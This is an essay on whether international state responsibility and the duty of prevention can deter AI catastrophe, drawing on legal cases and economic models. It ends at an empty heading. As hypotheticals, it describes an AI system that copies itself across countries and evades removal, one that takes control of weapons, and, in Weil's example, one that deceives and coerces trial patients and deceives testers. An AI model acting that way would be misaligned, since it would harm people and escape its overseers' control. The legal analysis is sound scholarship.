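# Whether after-the-fact state responsibility can deter irreversible AI catastrophe

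## How state responsibility and the duty of prevention work

State responsibility is the part of international law that governs what happens after a state breaks an obligation to other states. It mostly works after the fact. The injured government complains, and if the complaint succeeds, the other government usually pays. Some lawyers want to apply the same idea to artificial intelligence, so that a government that lets a company on its soil build something dangerous must answer to the countries harmed. But some of the AI accidents people fear would leave nobody to complain, and others might never end, so it is unclear whether the prospect of answering for harm later can make a government careful now.

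Defenders of the existing law reply that governments also have a duty to prevent serious harm, and that it binds them before anyone gets hurt. Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different kinds of rule.

### Two layers of rules

A primary rule sets out what a state must or must not do. For example, a state may not invade its neighbour and must protect foreign embassies. A secondary rule sets out what follows when a state breaks a primary one, such as whether it has to pay and who may complain. Critics who doubt that state responsibility can deter an AI catastrophe are criticising the secondary rules, while defenders are relying on a primary rule. A primary rule is legally binding even when nobody can enforce it, but whether it then changes what a government does is a factual question that legal texts can't settle.

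The standard statement of both layers comes from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of 34 lawyers who draft texts on international law that governments may adopt or not. In 2001 it finished two texts, neither of which is a treaty. The articles on state responsibility set out secondary rules for international law as a whole, and the articles on prevention of transboundary harm set out a primary rule for hazardous activities whose effects cross borders. In December 2001 the General Assembly took note of the responsibility articles and left open whether they should become a treaty. Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, in *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*, expect it to do the same with the Commission's newest articles. Courts nonetheless routinely rely on the responsibility articles and treat much of their content as customary law, which binds states because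 they generally follow it and accept it as law.

Under those articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own act. This includes the conduct of ministers, soldiers, judges and regulators, and of private people who exercise governmental powers or act on a government's instructions or under its direction or control. It does not include the conduct of an ordinary AI company's staff, so if their system wrecks a hospital network abroad, that is the company's act and not, in law, the state's.

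The state can still be responsible, because an omission counts as conduct. If its regulators knew what the company was doing and did nothing, their inaction is attributable to the state, and the only remaining question is whether the state had a duty to act. During the American Civil War, for example, a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy. The American minister in London warned the British government what the ship was for, but the government let it sail. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal held that Britain, as a neutral, had failed to use due diligence, and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025), a talk to the Council of Europe's legal advisers, places that arbitration near the start of a line of cases leading to the 2025 climate opinion of the International Court of Justice (ICJ).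 In that opinion, the Court said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies.

### The duty of prevention

The most quoted version of the duty comes from the ICJ's *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that nobody could have laid them without Albania noticing, since Albania kept a close watch on the channel. It also found that Albania had had time to warn the ships and did nothing. The Court held that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used for ..." that violate the rights of other states.

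*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that this duty has two conditions. The state must know of the potential harm, and there must be a real possibility that reasonable action on its part would prevent or reduce it. The danger's presence on the state's territory is not enough to prove knowledge. But the Court recognized that a victim has difficulty proving what happened inside another country, and it let Britain rely on inferences from circumstantial evidence. A state injured by an AI system trained in secret abroad would need the same allowance.

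The word "knowingly" does not settle how much a government has to know. In his *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, urged his colleagues to look more closely at what a state "ought to have known". He pointed out that the test historically included the vigilance expected of a good government in spotting risks, and that better technology raises what a state should be able to spot. Governments have been more cautious about their computer networks. In 2021 a UN group of government experts described the relevant knowledge as being aware of a harmful operation or having received good-faith notice of it, and, as UNIDIR notes, did not impose a duty to monitor everything. The difference matters for AI because a government that never tests the models built on its territory may not know that one of them is dangerous. Its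 ignorance is a defence under the experts' narrower test, but may itself be a breach under the broader one Oyarzábal described.

Article 3 of the 2001 prevention articles applies to lawful activities that carry a risk of harm through their physical consequences. Lawyers dispute whether building an AI model is such an activity. Where the article applies, the state of origin must take "all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm", or at least to minimise the risk of it. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, and it need not be serious. The articles define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, so a government can't dismiss a catastrophe merely because it is unlikely.

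Both versions are what lawyers call obligations of conduct, which require effort but not a guaranteed result. Lawyers judge that effort by a standard of care called due diligence, under which the state must use adequate means and do its utmost. According to Ridings, what this requires depends on the size and urgency of the risk, the state of technology and the means of the particular state. The state must both pass suitable rules and monitor compliance, so a strict AI statute without inspectors would not be enough. In their opinions on climate change, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights called the standard "heightened" or "enhanced", while the ICJ and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called it "stringent". Ridings fairly objects that neither the ICJ nor the Tribunal explained what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one.

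One result is easy to miss. A government that took every reasonable precaution has breached nothing, however terrible the accident that follows, and it owes the victims no reparation for a wrongful act. Responsibility of this kind attaches to carelessness. (Whether carelessness that happens to hurt nobody is already a breach is a separate quarrel.)

### What follows from a breach

Suppose a government knew that a company was about to release a dangerous system and could have stopped it, but did nothing, and people in another country died. Under the 2001 responsibility articles, the government must first end the breach if it is still going on, which lawyers call cessation. Here that would mean regulating the company. If the circumstances call for it, the government must also give assurances that the breach will not happen again, and a new licensing law might be enough. Both obligations concern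 future conduct, and they require only the precautions the government should already have been taking.

The responsible state must then make reparation in one or more of three forms. Restitution means putting things back as they were, unless that is impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit. Compensation is money for damage that can be priced, including loss of life. Satisfaction is for injuries that money can't repair, and takes the form of an acknowledgement, an apology or perhaps a court's declaration that the state broke the law. All three are meant to make the victim whole rather than to punish the state, and the articles contain nothing like the punitive damages of American courts. This limits deterrence, because a government that expects to escape half the claims against it can expect to pay for only about half the damage.

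Even the rules on compensation are under review. The Commission debated a first report on them in July 2026, and Oyarzábal (2026) argued there that compensation should depend on the kind of primary obligation the state broke. Nobody can yet look up how much compensation a state would owe for failing to prevent an AI disaster.

If the responsible state refuses to do any of this, the injured state may take countermeasures. It can suspend one of its own obligations to the responsible state, under a trade or aviation agreement for example, until that state complies. It must first demand compliance, its response must be proportionate, and it may not use force. Countermeasures are a form of self-help, so they work best for states with something to withhold. A small country harmed by a large country's AI company may have very little to withhold.

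The right to invoke responsibility, which means formally claiming that another state is responsible, belongs primarily to the injured state. But some duties, called obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"), are owed to all states. Under Article 48 of the responsibility articles, a state can invoke responsibility for the breach of such a duty even if it was not injured itself. It can demand an end to the breach, assurances that it will not be repeated, and reparation on behalf of the victims. A related rule covers duties under treaties that protect a common interest, and the ICJ relied on it to let Belgium sue Senegal for failing to prosecute a former dictator of Chad, and later to let The Gambia sue Myanmar over genocide. Whether a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe would be owed to all states is an open question. How to identify such duties in general is unsettled enough that the International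 Law Commission made it a new topic on 30 July 2026, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026).

A state may have the right to complain of a breach but no court that can hear its complaint. Because states are legally equal and no higher authority can summon them, the ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that have consented. They can consent to a single case, through a treaty clause, or by a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general. Neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading AI developers are, has a general declaration in force. The Court would still need their consent even though the duty in question is owed to all states, because it held in the *East Timor* case of 1995 that the *erga omnes* character of a rule and consent to jurisdiction are separate.

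*Corfu Channel* shows that consent can give a court jurisdiction without ensuring that the state cooperates. Britain could bring the case because the Court read a letter from Albania as accepting its jurisdiction. Albania later denied that the Court could set the amount of compensation and stayed away from that stage of the case. The Court awarded Britain £843,947 in December 1949, but Albania did not settle the matter until the 1990s.

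### The unsettled status of due diligence in 2026

Lawyers have used the phrase "due diligence" for a century and a half without agreeing on what kind of concept it is. The International Law Commission took up the question in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, as Special Rapporteur, the member who prepares its reports on a topic. Her first report (A/CN.4/792, dated 4 March 2026) is preliminary and, according to the Commission's official guide, *Due diligence in international law*, reviews earlier work, gathers material from the late nineteenth century onwards and identifies the questions to examine. Members debated the report from 30 June, and Ridings summed up on 7 July. The Commission's bulletin does not show any draft rules going to the drafting committee afterwards, although rules on several other topics did go there that session.

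In her 2025 talk, Ridings described two main ways of understanding due diligence. It may be a duty in its own right, as the *Corfu Channel* sentence suggests, and governments have revived that version in their statements about cyberspace. Or it may be only a standard of conduct for measuring whether a state has complied with some other duty. (She also mentioned specific treaty duties, which scholars have studied less.) The distinction matters a lot for AI because it changes what an injured state must show. If due diligence is only a standard, the state must first find a primary rule that covers AI, and the best developed candidate developed around pollution. If it is a duty in its own right, the state has to show only that the harm violated its rights and that the other government knowingly let it happen.

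The debate did not settle the point. Oyarzábal noted that most of the states that addressed the ICJ in the climate proceedings had tied due diligence to primary obligations in some way. Several went further and argued for a free-standing duty with no threshold of significant harm and no restriction to the environment. He suggested treating the general rule against harming other states as the foundation, prevention as its elaboration for the environment, and due diligence as the standard for judging compliance with prevention. But he agreed with Ridings that it was too early to say firmly whether due diligence belongs among the primary or the secondary rules. His statement doesn't show how the other 33 members view the question.

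He raised a further doubt because the old cases tie the duty to territory, which is awkward for AI in practice. A company may have its offices in one country and run its model on servers in several others, and it is not obvious which government then has to step in.

There is some reason to expect slow progress. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, set up a study group on the same subject, due diligence. In *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, French and Stephens (2014) sought to establish whether different fields of law understand the term in the same way. According to Oyarzábal, the group ended because it lacked a workable method.

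### Three grades of catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" covers events that differ enormously in what they would leave of this legal machinery.

A survivable catastrophe is a very large harm that ends and leaves states able to claim and pay compensation. For example, AI agents run by a company in one country could shut down a neighbour's power grid for three weeks in winter. Thousands would die and the economy would shrink, but engineers would restore the grid and both governments would survive. Every remedy in the 2001 articles would be available, at least on paper, and the obstacles would be the usual ones of proof, consent and willingness to pay.

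In an uncontainable catastrophe, states survive but cannot stop or reverse the harm. For example, an AI system might copy itself onto computers in dozens of countries, earn money to rent more, and come back each time somebody removes it. Governments could still bring and answer claims. Cessation, however, would achieve little, because the careless state could end its breach by regulating its companies without stopping the system that had already escaped. Restitution would be impossible, and compensation would have to cover damage that keeps growing, so nobody could calculate a final total.

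An extinction-level catastrophe would leave no functioning state to bring or answer a claim, and no court to hear one. The usual example is an AI system that gains enough control over weapons or biological laboratories to kill nearly everyone. The duty of prevention would have applied in full until then, and a government that ignored it would have broken the law, but nobody would be left to invoke the legal consequences.

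These grades are not clearly separated. A system that escapes from a laboratory might be recaptured in a week or never, and a government deciding whether to let a company go ahead will often not know which grade of disaster it is risking.

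## A worked example of one government and one risky AI training run

Suppose a company wants to begin a training run, the months of computation in which an AI model learns from data, and its government has the power to make it wait. Experts put the chance that the finished system will cause a catastrophe at 3%. If the government holds the run back for six months while outside testers examine the company's safeguards, that chance falls to 2%. The delay costs the country $2 billion in lost business. (All the numbers in this example are invented, and no minister will ever have figures this tidy.)

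A government that looks only at its own country's gains and losses will order the delay when

Δp × (L + q × R) > c

Here Δp is the cut in the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss the country itself would suffer, R is the reparation it would owe to other states, q is the chance that it would have to pay, and c is the cost of the precaution. If c is $2 billion and Δp is one percentage point, L + qR has to be more than $200 billion.

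In the first case, the catastrophe happens entirely abroad and does $500 billion of damage, so L is zero and R is $500 billion. The delay is worthwhile for the world as a whole, because it costs $2 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected damage. But the government gains only from the reduction in what it expects to pay. If it is certain to pay in full, it orders the delay. If it thinks it has only a 10% chance of paying, then qR is $50 billion, the delay is worth half a billion dollars to it, and it lets the run go ahead. A certain payment capped at $50 billion has the same effect. The chance of paying in full would have to be above 40% to change the decision, and a cap below $200 billion would not change it even if payment were certain.

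If the testers could get the same cut in risk for $200 million, the threshold would drop to $20 billion, and even the 10% chance of paying would be enough. A weak threat of reparation can therefore still motivate cheap precautions, but it is less likely to motivate expensive ones, such as holding back a leading company for half a year.

In an extinction-level catastrophe, q is zero because nobody is left to claim or to pay, so the size of R makes no difference. Only L counts, and it would exist without any law.

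### Why a government may disregard its own loss

L would be enormous in that case. If each life is valued at $10 million, a country of 50 million people would itself lose $500 trillion. The host of AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, says American regulators use roughly that value per life. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is then worth $5 trillion, or 2,500 times the cost of the delay, and a cut of four in a million would break even. A government that believed these numbers would have enough reason to delay the run without international law.

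This means the law of reparation adds nothing where the stakes are highest, as the sceptics say. But it also means that a government that lets such a run go ahead already has enough incentive to stop it, so something else must have gone wrong.

The most likely explanation is that ministers misjudge the probability. If they think extinction by AI is science fiction, they will set Δp so close to zero that Δp times $500 trillion can be less than $2 billion. The same mistake undermines the legal threat, because Δp multiplies the reparation as well as the loss. Suppose ministers believe the delay cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point instead of a full point. Even if they are certain they would have to pay $500 billion after a catastrophe, the threat adds only $500 million to the value they place on delay, and they let the run go ahead. Daniel Filan, the AXRP host, raised a similar objection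 with his guest, the law professor Gabriel Weil. Weil had said that a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world may look acceptable to a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion, but not to the world. Filan replied that many people think the overall danger from AI is far higher than that, high enough to be bad for the company too, in which case the problem may be irrationality more than incentives. His objection is even stronger for governments, because they stand to lose a whole country rather than a business.

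Rivalry changes the calculation in two ways. First, a government may fear that if its own company waits, a foreign competitor will hurry, so a delay that cuts the risk at home by one percentage point will add most of a point abroad. If the net cut is only a fifth of a point, the threshold rises from $200 billion to $1 trillion. Second, ministers will add to c, on top of lost business, whatever loss they expect from coming second. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pressure on AI companies, which race ahead at the expense of safety work. The prospect of paying reparation does nothing to slow the foreign competitor.

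Elections can also make the delay look less worthwhile. A catastrophe at home that cost $600 billion, spread evenly over ten years, would be three times as large as needed to justify the delay. But a minister with two years left in office who cares only about those two years would count just $120 billion of it, which is too little. Reparation comes later still, because a claim cannot start until the harm has happened and may then take years. By then a different minister will usually be in office, and taxpayers will pay rather than any minister.

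These failings all occur outside law too, and they explain why the sceptics are unconvinced by the reply that no government wants to destroy its own country.

### What economists worked out about companies

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied the same weakness in ordinary accident law. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities, making people pay for the harm they do and making them follow safety rules beforehand. He named four factors that decide between them: whether the authority or the people running the activity know more about the danger, the administrative cost, the chance that whoever caused the harm couldn't pay for it in full, and the chance that nobody would sue them at all.

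Those last two lower qR in the example, and both are at their worst in an AI catastrophe. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to be directly constrained in important ways, but he did not want to abandon liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), a companion paper, finds that using both together is generally better, because a regulator may misjudge the risk, while liability deters less when injurers escape suit or run out of money. This fits AI companies fairly well but states less well, because a government can inspect a company's premises and refuse it a licence, and no higher authority has comparable power over a government.

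American law calls a person "judgment proof" if their assets are too small to cover a court's award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. The extra $70,000 doesn't affect how careful that person is, since they can't lose more than $30,000. He also imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

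In the underlying model, x is what an injurer spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, ℓ is the harm, and y is the injurer's assets. The best level of care for everyone together minimises x + p(x)ℓ. If y is smaller than ℓ, a risk-neutral injurer who must pay for every accident minimises x + p(x)y instead. The injurer then takes too little care, and below some level of assets takes none. For a state, y is the lesser of what it could pay and what others could make it pay.

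A legal cap on liability works like a shortage of assets. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident at the amount of insurance available to the industry. As Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap gets money to victims quickly but doesn't limit the risk of harm. Weil wrote in Noema that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether it gets bigger. An uncontainable catastrophe is an extreme case of this, because the damage keeps growing after the responsible state can pay no more.

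One of Shavell's results supports the defenders of international law, however. He compared strict liability, under which the injurer pays for any accident it causes, with negligence, under which it pays only if it took too little care. Under negligence, proper care removes the injurer's liability entirely, rather than only making an accident less likely. This gives the injurer a stronger incentive, so it will take proper care even if its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm at stake.

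Like a negligence rule, the duty of prevention imposes no liability on a government that took proper care. The formula above instead assumed that the government would owe R after any catastrophe, however careful it had been. If ordering the delay ends its liability, the government saves its entire expected payment, which is 3% of qR rather than 1%. With L still at zero, the threshold falls from $200 billion to about $67 billion. The table compares what the delay is worth to the government under each rule with its cost of $2 billion.

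| What the government expects to pay after a catastrophe abroad | Worth of the delay if it owes reparation regardless of care | Worth of the delay if care ends its liability |
|---|---|---|
| $500bn, certain | $5bn | $15bn |
| $500bn, 15% chance | $0.75bn | $2.25bn |
| $500bn, 10% chance | $0.5bn | $1.5bn |
| $50bn cap, certain | $0.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Nothing, because nobody survives to claim | $0 | $0 |

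A 15% chance of paying is now enough, but a 10% chance is still too low, and so is the $50 billion cap. If the risk had started at 5% and fallen to 4%, both would have been enough. So the simplest form of the sceptical argument underrates the law for any catastrophe that leaves someone able to claim.

The advantage depends on the government knowing what due diligence requires. Ministers gain less from being careful if they expect a court to blame them, or to excuse them, whatever they do. Because the standard is still so vague, the incentive will be less sharp between states than the one Shavell found. The advantage does not extend to extinction, where the liability is zero and three per cent of it is therefore also zero.

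### Charging for near misses

If nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, perhaps somebody could collect them after smaller ones that might easily have been worse. Weil (2024) proposes this for American tort law, under which injured people sue private parties, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. In the paper behind the proposal, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. When a company causes harm it can pay for, he would have courts add the expected cost of those catastrophes to the bill as punitive damages, which are awarded on top of the victim's actual loss.

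In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. When the system can't find enough patients honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the 100 harmed patients, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

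In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a general formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect damages, here $2 billion. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss and C_T is the total expected loss that the company can pay for, so each patient's share is a hundredth. The last fraction reflects how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by a tenth. E_A is the average across all the injuries. The aim is to concentrate the punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would also prevent the worst outcomes.

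The company pays the $2 billion only if the trial goes wrong in the smaller way. If the odds of that were even, it would expect to pay $1 billion for a risk that costs the world $2 billion. The formula can correct for this because C_T is the *expected* loss. At even odds, C_T is $5 million, each patient's share doubles to $40 million, and the expected bill is $2 billion again. But Weil then suggests that calculating C_T means estimating the harm the system has actually done, and a court that did so would not make this correction.

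His bigger worry is that near misses might not happen. On AXRP he argued that his scheme can work without them, as long as companies expect them. But if a class of AI system tends either to behave well or to fail catastrophically, companies will have no reason to expect near misses. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that would cost them money without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil concedes both points and says other policies would have to cover such cases.

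American law is an obstacle too. Courts award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the actual loss. In the trial the multiple would be 200. Weil told Filan that courts were unlikely to make such a large change on their own, though legislatures could. He would make companies that don't believe in the danger buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious insurer has to agree before they release anything. According to Weil, insurance policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, so he needs the punitive damages as well.

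### Would it work between states?

In a cross-border version of the same trial, the patients live in one country and the company is in another, whose regulators knew that the system had deceived its testers and did nothing. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the patients' government can recover the $10 million, because somebody suffered that damage, but it has no basis for claiming the $2 billion, which represents damage that nobody suffered.

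The Commission deliberately left out punitive damages. A 2000 draft would have allowed damages reflecting the gravity of the breach in the most serious cases, but governments objected, and the Commission removed the clause before adopting the final text in 2001. The umpire in the *Lusitania* cases of 1923 had already refused to award punitive damages against Germany, in an American claim for passengers who died when a German submarine sank a British liner.

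So Weil's proposal fails by a wide margin between states under the existing rules, because a government that expects to pay $10 million for a near miss will not spend $2 billion to avoid it.

Changing the rule would not be enough. An international court would have to estimate the damage from a catastrophe that didn't happen, and it could do so only if the accused state had consented to its jurisdiction. A state with a large AI industry seems unlikely to consent to a system in which $10 million of damage can cost it $2 billion. Weil's safeguard against disbelief, requiring companies to buy insurance, would also be lost, because nobody can require a government to buy it. Weil says that tort law alone doesn't solve the problem of international coordination. He suggests a treaty under which the United States, China and others would enforce each other's tort judgments, but doubts that it is feasible.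 He adds that private lawsuits start to break down if governments nationalise AI.

States can agree to pay penalties in the right setting. The members of the European Union have given its Court of Justice the power to fine them for ignoring its judgments. In June 2024 the court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each day of further delay, over its treatment of asylum seekers. These fines don't require proof that anyone suffered a loss. But the Union can deduct unpaid fines from the money it sends to a member state, and no organisation has similar leverage over the countries where the leading AI companies are based.

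A government could also adopt Weil's rule for its own companies and let foreign victims sue in its courts. I think this is his proposal's most useful contribution to international law.

It would direct the threat at the company, which can lose its own money, and it could count toward the state's duty of prevention. After a near miss, an injured state could also demand that the careless state end its breach and give assurances about the future. Real restrictions on the next training run would be worth far more to the injured state than $10 million.

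### Who makes the argument about AI

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on OECD.AI, puts the argument most bluntly. It says that liability, fines and criminal penalties may deal with some harms but "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". The essay supports a call, launched in September 2025, for governments to agree on things that AI must never do. OECD.AI is a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that also publishes outside contributors, and a disclaimer says the essay's opinions are its authors' and not necessarily the OECD's.

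The sentence is about penalties in general, mostly for developers, and doesn't mention state responsibility. It is also too sweeping, because a fine for starting a training run without permission can be imposed before anyone has lost control of a system, and so can deter. The essay's own remedy depends on such penalties. It would require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross the red lines, as nuclear operators must show that an accident is extremely improbable before they switch on a reactor. The essay acknowledges that many developers of today's language models probably couldn't prove this. Somebody would then have to stop them and punish those who went ahead anyway.

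Sergey Sayapin, a law professor in Almaty, comes closer to the international question in *International Law for a Fragile World* (April 2026). He writes that legality "that activates only after breach arrives too late", because by then the harm from an AI failure or an engineered organism may be irreversible. He also argues that many companies in many countries contribute to an AI system, and its behaviour may not trace back to any one decision, so responsibility can remain in legal doctrine after real control has gone. This is another reason to expect a low q in the formula.

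But if a government has a duty to assess the risk of a training run and doesn't, it has arguably broken that duty before the run begins, so a response to the breach could still come before any disaster. Sayapin's proposal relies on this. He wants due diligence to become a continuous duty to look for risks and reduce them, with joint oversight by several states and compulsory assessments before companies deploy high-impact systems. Sceptics can cite his diagnosis, but he proposes a stronger version of what the defenders want.

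International lawyers also have doubts about state responsibility that have little to do with extinction. A workshop in Bristol in spring 2026 discussed whether the subject was in crisis, and the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, published the results that November. Allinson (2026) introduces them in *State Responsibility in Crisis*. She argues that the law grew out of disputes in which one state injured another and it was fairly easy to trace how the act caused the damage, whereas today's problems involve coalitions, contractors and private companies. She mentions AI-supported systems only as one item among many. Friškovec (2026), in *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations*, reports that some contributors were optimistic and others sceptical. Their complaints included vague primary rules, confusion about causation and the law's failure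 to deal with non-state actors. These difficulties would complicate a claim over a survivable AI catastrophe, where there is still a claimant and a court, so they would lower q but not to zero.

### What the argument proves

Reparation is a weak threat because it is owed only after a catastrophe. In the example, the government runs a 3% risk, so each dollar it might have to pay counts for only a few cents. Other states could penalize the carelessness itself before any catastrophe. Suppose they would probably notice that the government had let the run go ahead without testing, and would respond by suspending a trade or research agreement. If the chance of that is 50%, a loss of a little over $4 billion is enough to make the $2 billion delay worthwhile. Under the first formula, reparation would have the same effect only if a payment of more than $200 billion were certain to follow the catastrophe,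 and no amount would be enough if the catastrophe were extinction-level.

The sceptical argument therefore limits what sanctions can achieve after a catastrophe, but it does not weaken the duty to prevent one. That duty already binds the government on the day the company asks to start the run, when every state that might object still exists. Whether other states do object at that stage, and whether governments then change course, depends on how states behave and cannot be worked out from a formula.

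## Damage that could be priced: Trail Smelter and Cosmos 954

Governments sometimes pay each other for damage that crosses a border. In 1935 Canada paid the United States for harm done by a smelter's fumes, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid Canada after a Soviet satellite scattered pieces of its nuclear reactor across northern Canada. The law of reparation worked roughly as intended in both cases, so they can help show what it needs in order to work.

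### The smelter at Trail

Trail is a town in British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. A Canadian company smelted lead and zinc there, and in the mid-1920s it built two 409-foot chimneys and greatly increased production. By 1930 it was releasing about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month. The fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where they damaged crops and trees. J. H. Stroh, a farmer, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that it was doing harm, and paid some farmers. But in 1928 local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent.

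By then the two governments were involved. They asked a joint commission to assess the damage, and in 1931 it estimated the total through the end of that year at $350,000. The fumes continued, so in 1935 the governments agreed by treaty that Canada would pay the $350,000 and that three arbitrators would decide the remaining questions. The arbitrators' decisions of 1938 and 1941 appear in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941).

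For the damage after 1931, the United States claimed $2,100,011.17, including interest. The arbitrators awarded $78,000, all of it for harm to farmland and timber. They accepted an approximate figure where the harm was certain and only its amount was in doubt. But they awarded nothing to local businesses whose customers had become poorer, because that loss was too indirect. They also awarded nothing for trees that might have grown from the seeds of dead ones.

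The more ambitious part of the tribunal's work was preventing future damage. From 1938 two scientists, one nominated by each government, ran a trial at Canada's expense, using balloons, aircraft and automatic recorders to find out how the gas travelled down the valley. The 1941 decision set hourly limits on sulphur, from zero to 11 tons, depending on the season, time of day, wind and turbulence. If a recorder halfway to the border detected too much gas while the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons an hour, or stop them if the air was too still to disperse them. The company had to send both governments a monthly summary, and investigators from either country could inspect the plant. Any further damage would require an indemnity even if the smelter had obeyed every limit, once the governments had agreed how to handle the claims.

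Trail Smelter, the founding case on compensation for cross-border pollution, was also about prevention. The arbitrators could order preventive measures because the treaty required them to decide what the smelter should do in future. A court hearing an ordinary claim for money may not have that power.

The United States had wanted a tougher rule that required a fixed payment whenever the recorded gas exceeded a certain concentration. This would have come close to Weil's idea of charging for near misses, since the payment would have been due whether or not any crop was damaged. The arbitrators rejected the proposal because they thought it would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

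The arbitrators found no damage between October 1937 and October 1940. It is hard to say how much the law contributed to this. The trial controls can't explain all of it, because the harmless period began several months before the controls. Emissions had fallen to 3,400 tons a month in 1932, partly because the company had built plants to turn sulphur into acid and partly because business was bad, but they had doubled by 1935. In June 1937, the month the arbitrators first met, the company installed equipment to absorb gas from its lead roasters. The prospect of an award may have encouraged that investment.

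### A reactor falls on Canada

On 24 January 1978 *Cosmos 954*, a Soviet satellite powered by a uranium reactor, broke up over Canada and dropped debris on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet government had given Canada no warning. Its ambassador said that the reactor should burn up completely and that any pollution would be insignificant. Canada's statement of claim, published with the final agreement in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), tells a different story. All but two of the fragments that searchers recovered were radioactive, and some were lethally so. (JAXA is Japan's space agency.)

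Canada and the Soviet Union had both joined the 1972 Liability Convention, a treaty on damage caused by space objects. Article II makes a state that launches an object "absolutely liable" for the damage it does on the ground, so Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, only that a Soviet satellite had caused the damage.

The search and clean-up lasted until October 1978 and cost nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. According to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, the claim covered only the costs beyond what Canada would have paid for the same staff and equipment anyway, and Canada did not ask for interest. Negotiations took until November 1980. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and little more than a fifth of what Canada had spent. Canada had reserved the right to claim for damage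 that came to light later, but it accepted the payment in full and final settlement.

The agreement did not expressly acknowledge Soviet liability, and writers disagree about what kind of precedent it set. The International Trade Centre's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, a guide to the treaty, counts it as the only application of the liability rules up to 2005. *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* treats it as a bilateral bargain that did not really apply the treaty. The second view seems closer to the text, which mentions neither the treaty nor fault. This matters for AI because Canada had also argued that absolute liability was now a general principle for all highly dangerous activities. Under such a principle, a state injured by a foreign AI system might not need a treaty to claim compensation, but a settlement without an admission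 of liability can't establish that the principle is law.

### Why these claims succeeded

Each case had a single source and a single injured state, and the evidence was unusually good. At Trail, recorders on both sides of the border had measured the gas for years. One fragment of Cosmos 954 had Cyrillic lettering on it, and Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs. The damage was also limited to one valley in the first case and to debris that people could find and remove in the second. In both cases, the government that owed the money survived, could easily afford it, and had reasons to stay on tolerable terms with the injured state.

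The injured states also did not have to prove that the other government had failed to use due diligence, which is the hardest issue in the law of prevention. Canada had accepted responsibility for the smelter's damage in the 1935 treaty, and the Soviet Union had accepted absolute liability in a 1972 treaty. States have made no similar treaty commitment to accept responsibility for damage caused by AI.

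A survivable AI catastrophe could meet some of these conditions. Suppose a foreign company's AI agents got into a country's hospital computers, and engineers spent six months removing them. The government could calculate the clean-up costs, much as Canada did after Cosmos 954 crashed there in 1978. It would be harder to show whose agents they were, particularly if several companies had adapted the same model.

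### Larger bills

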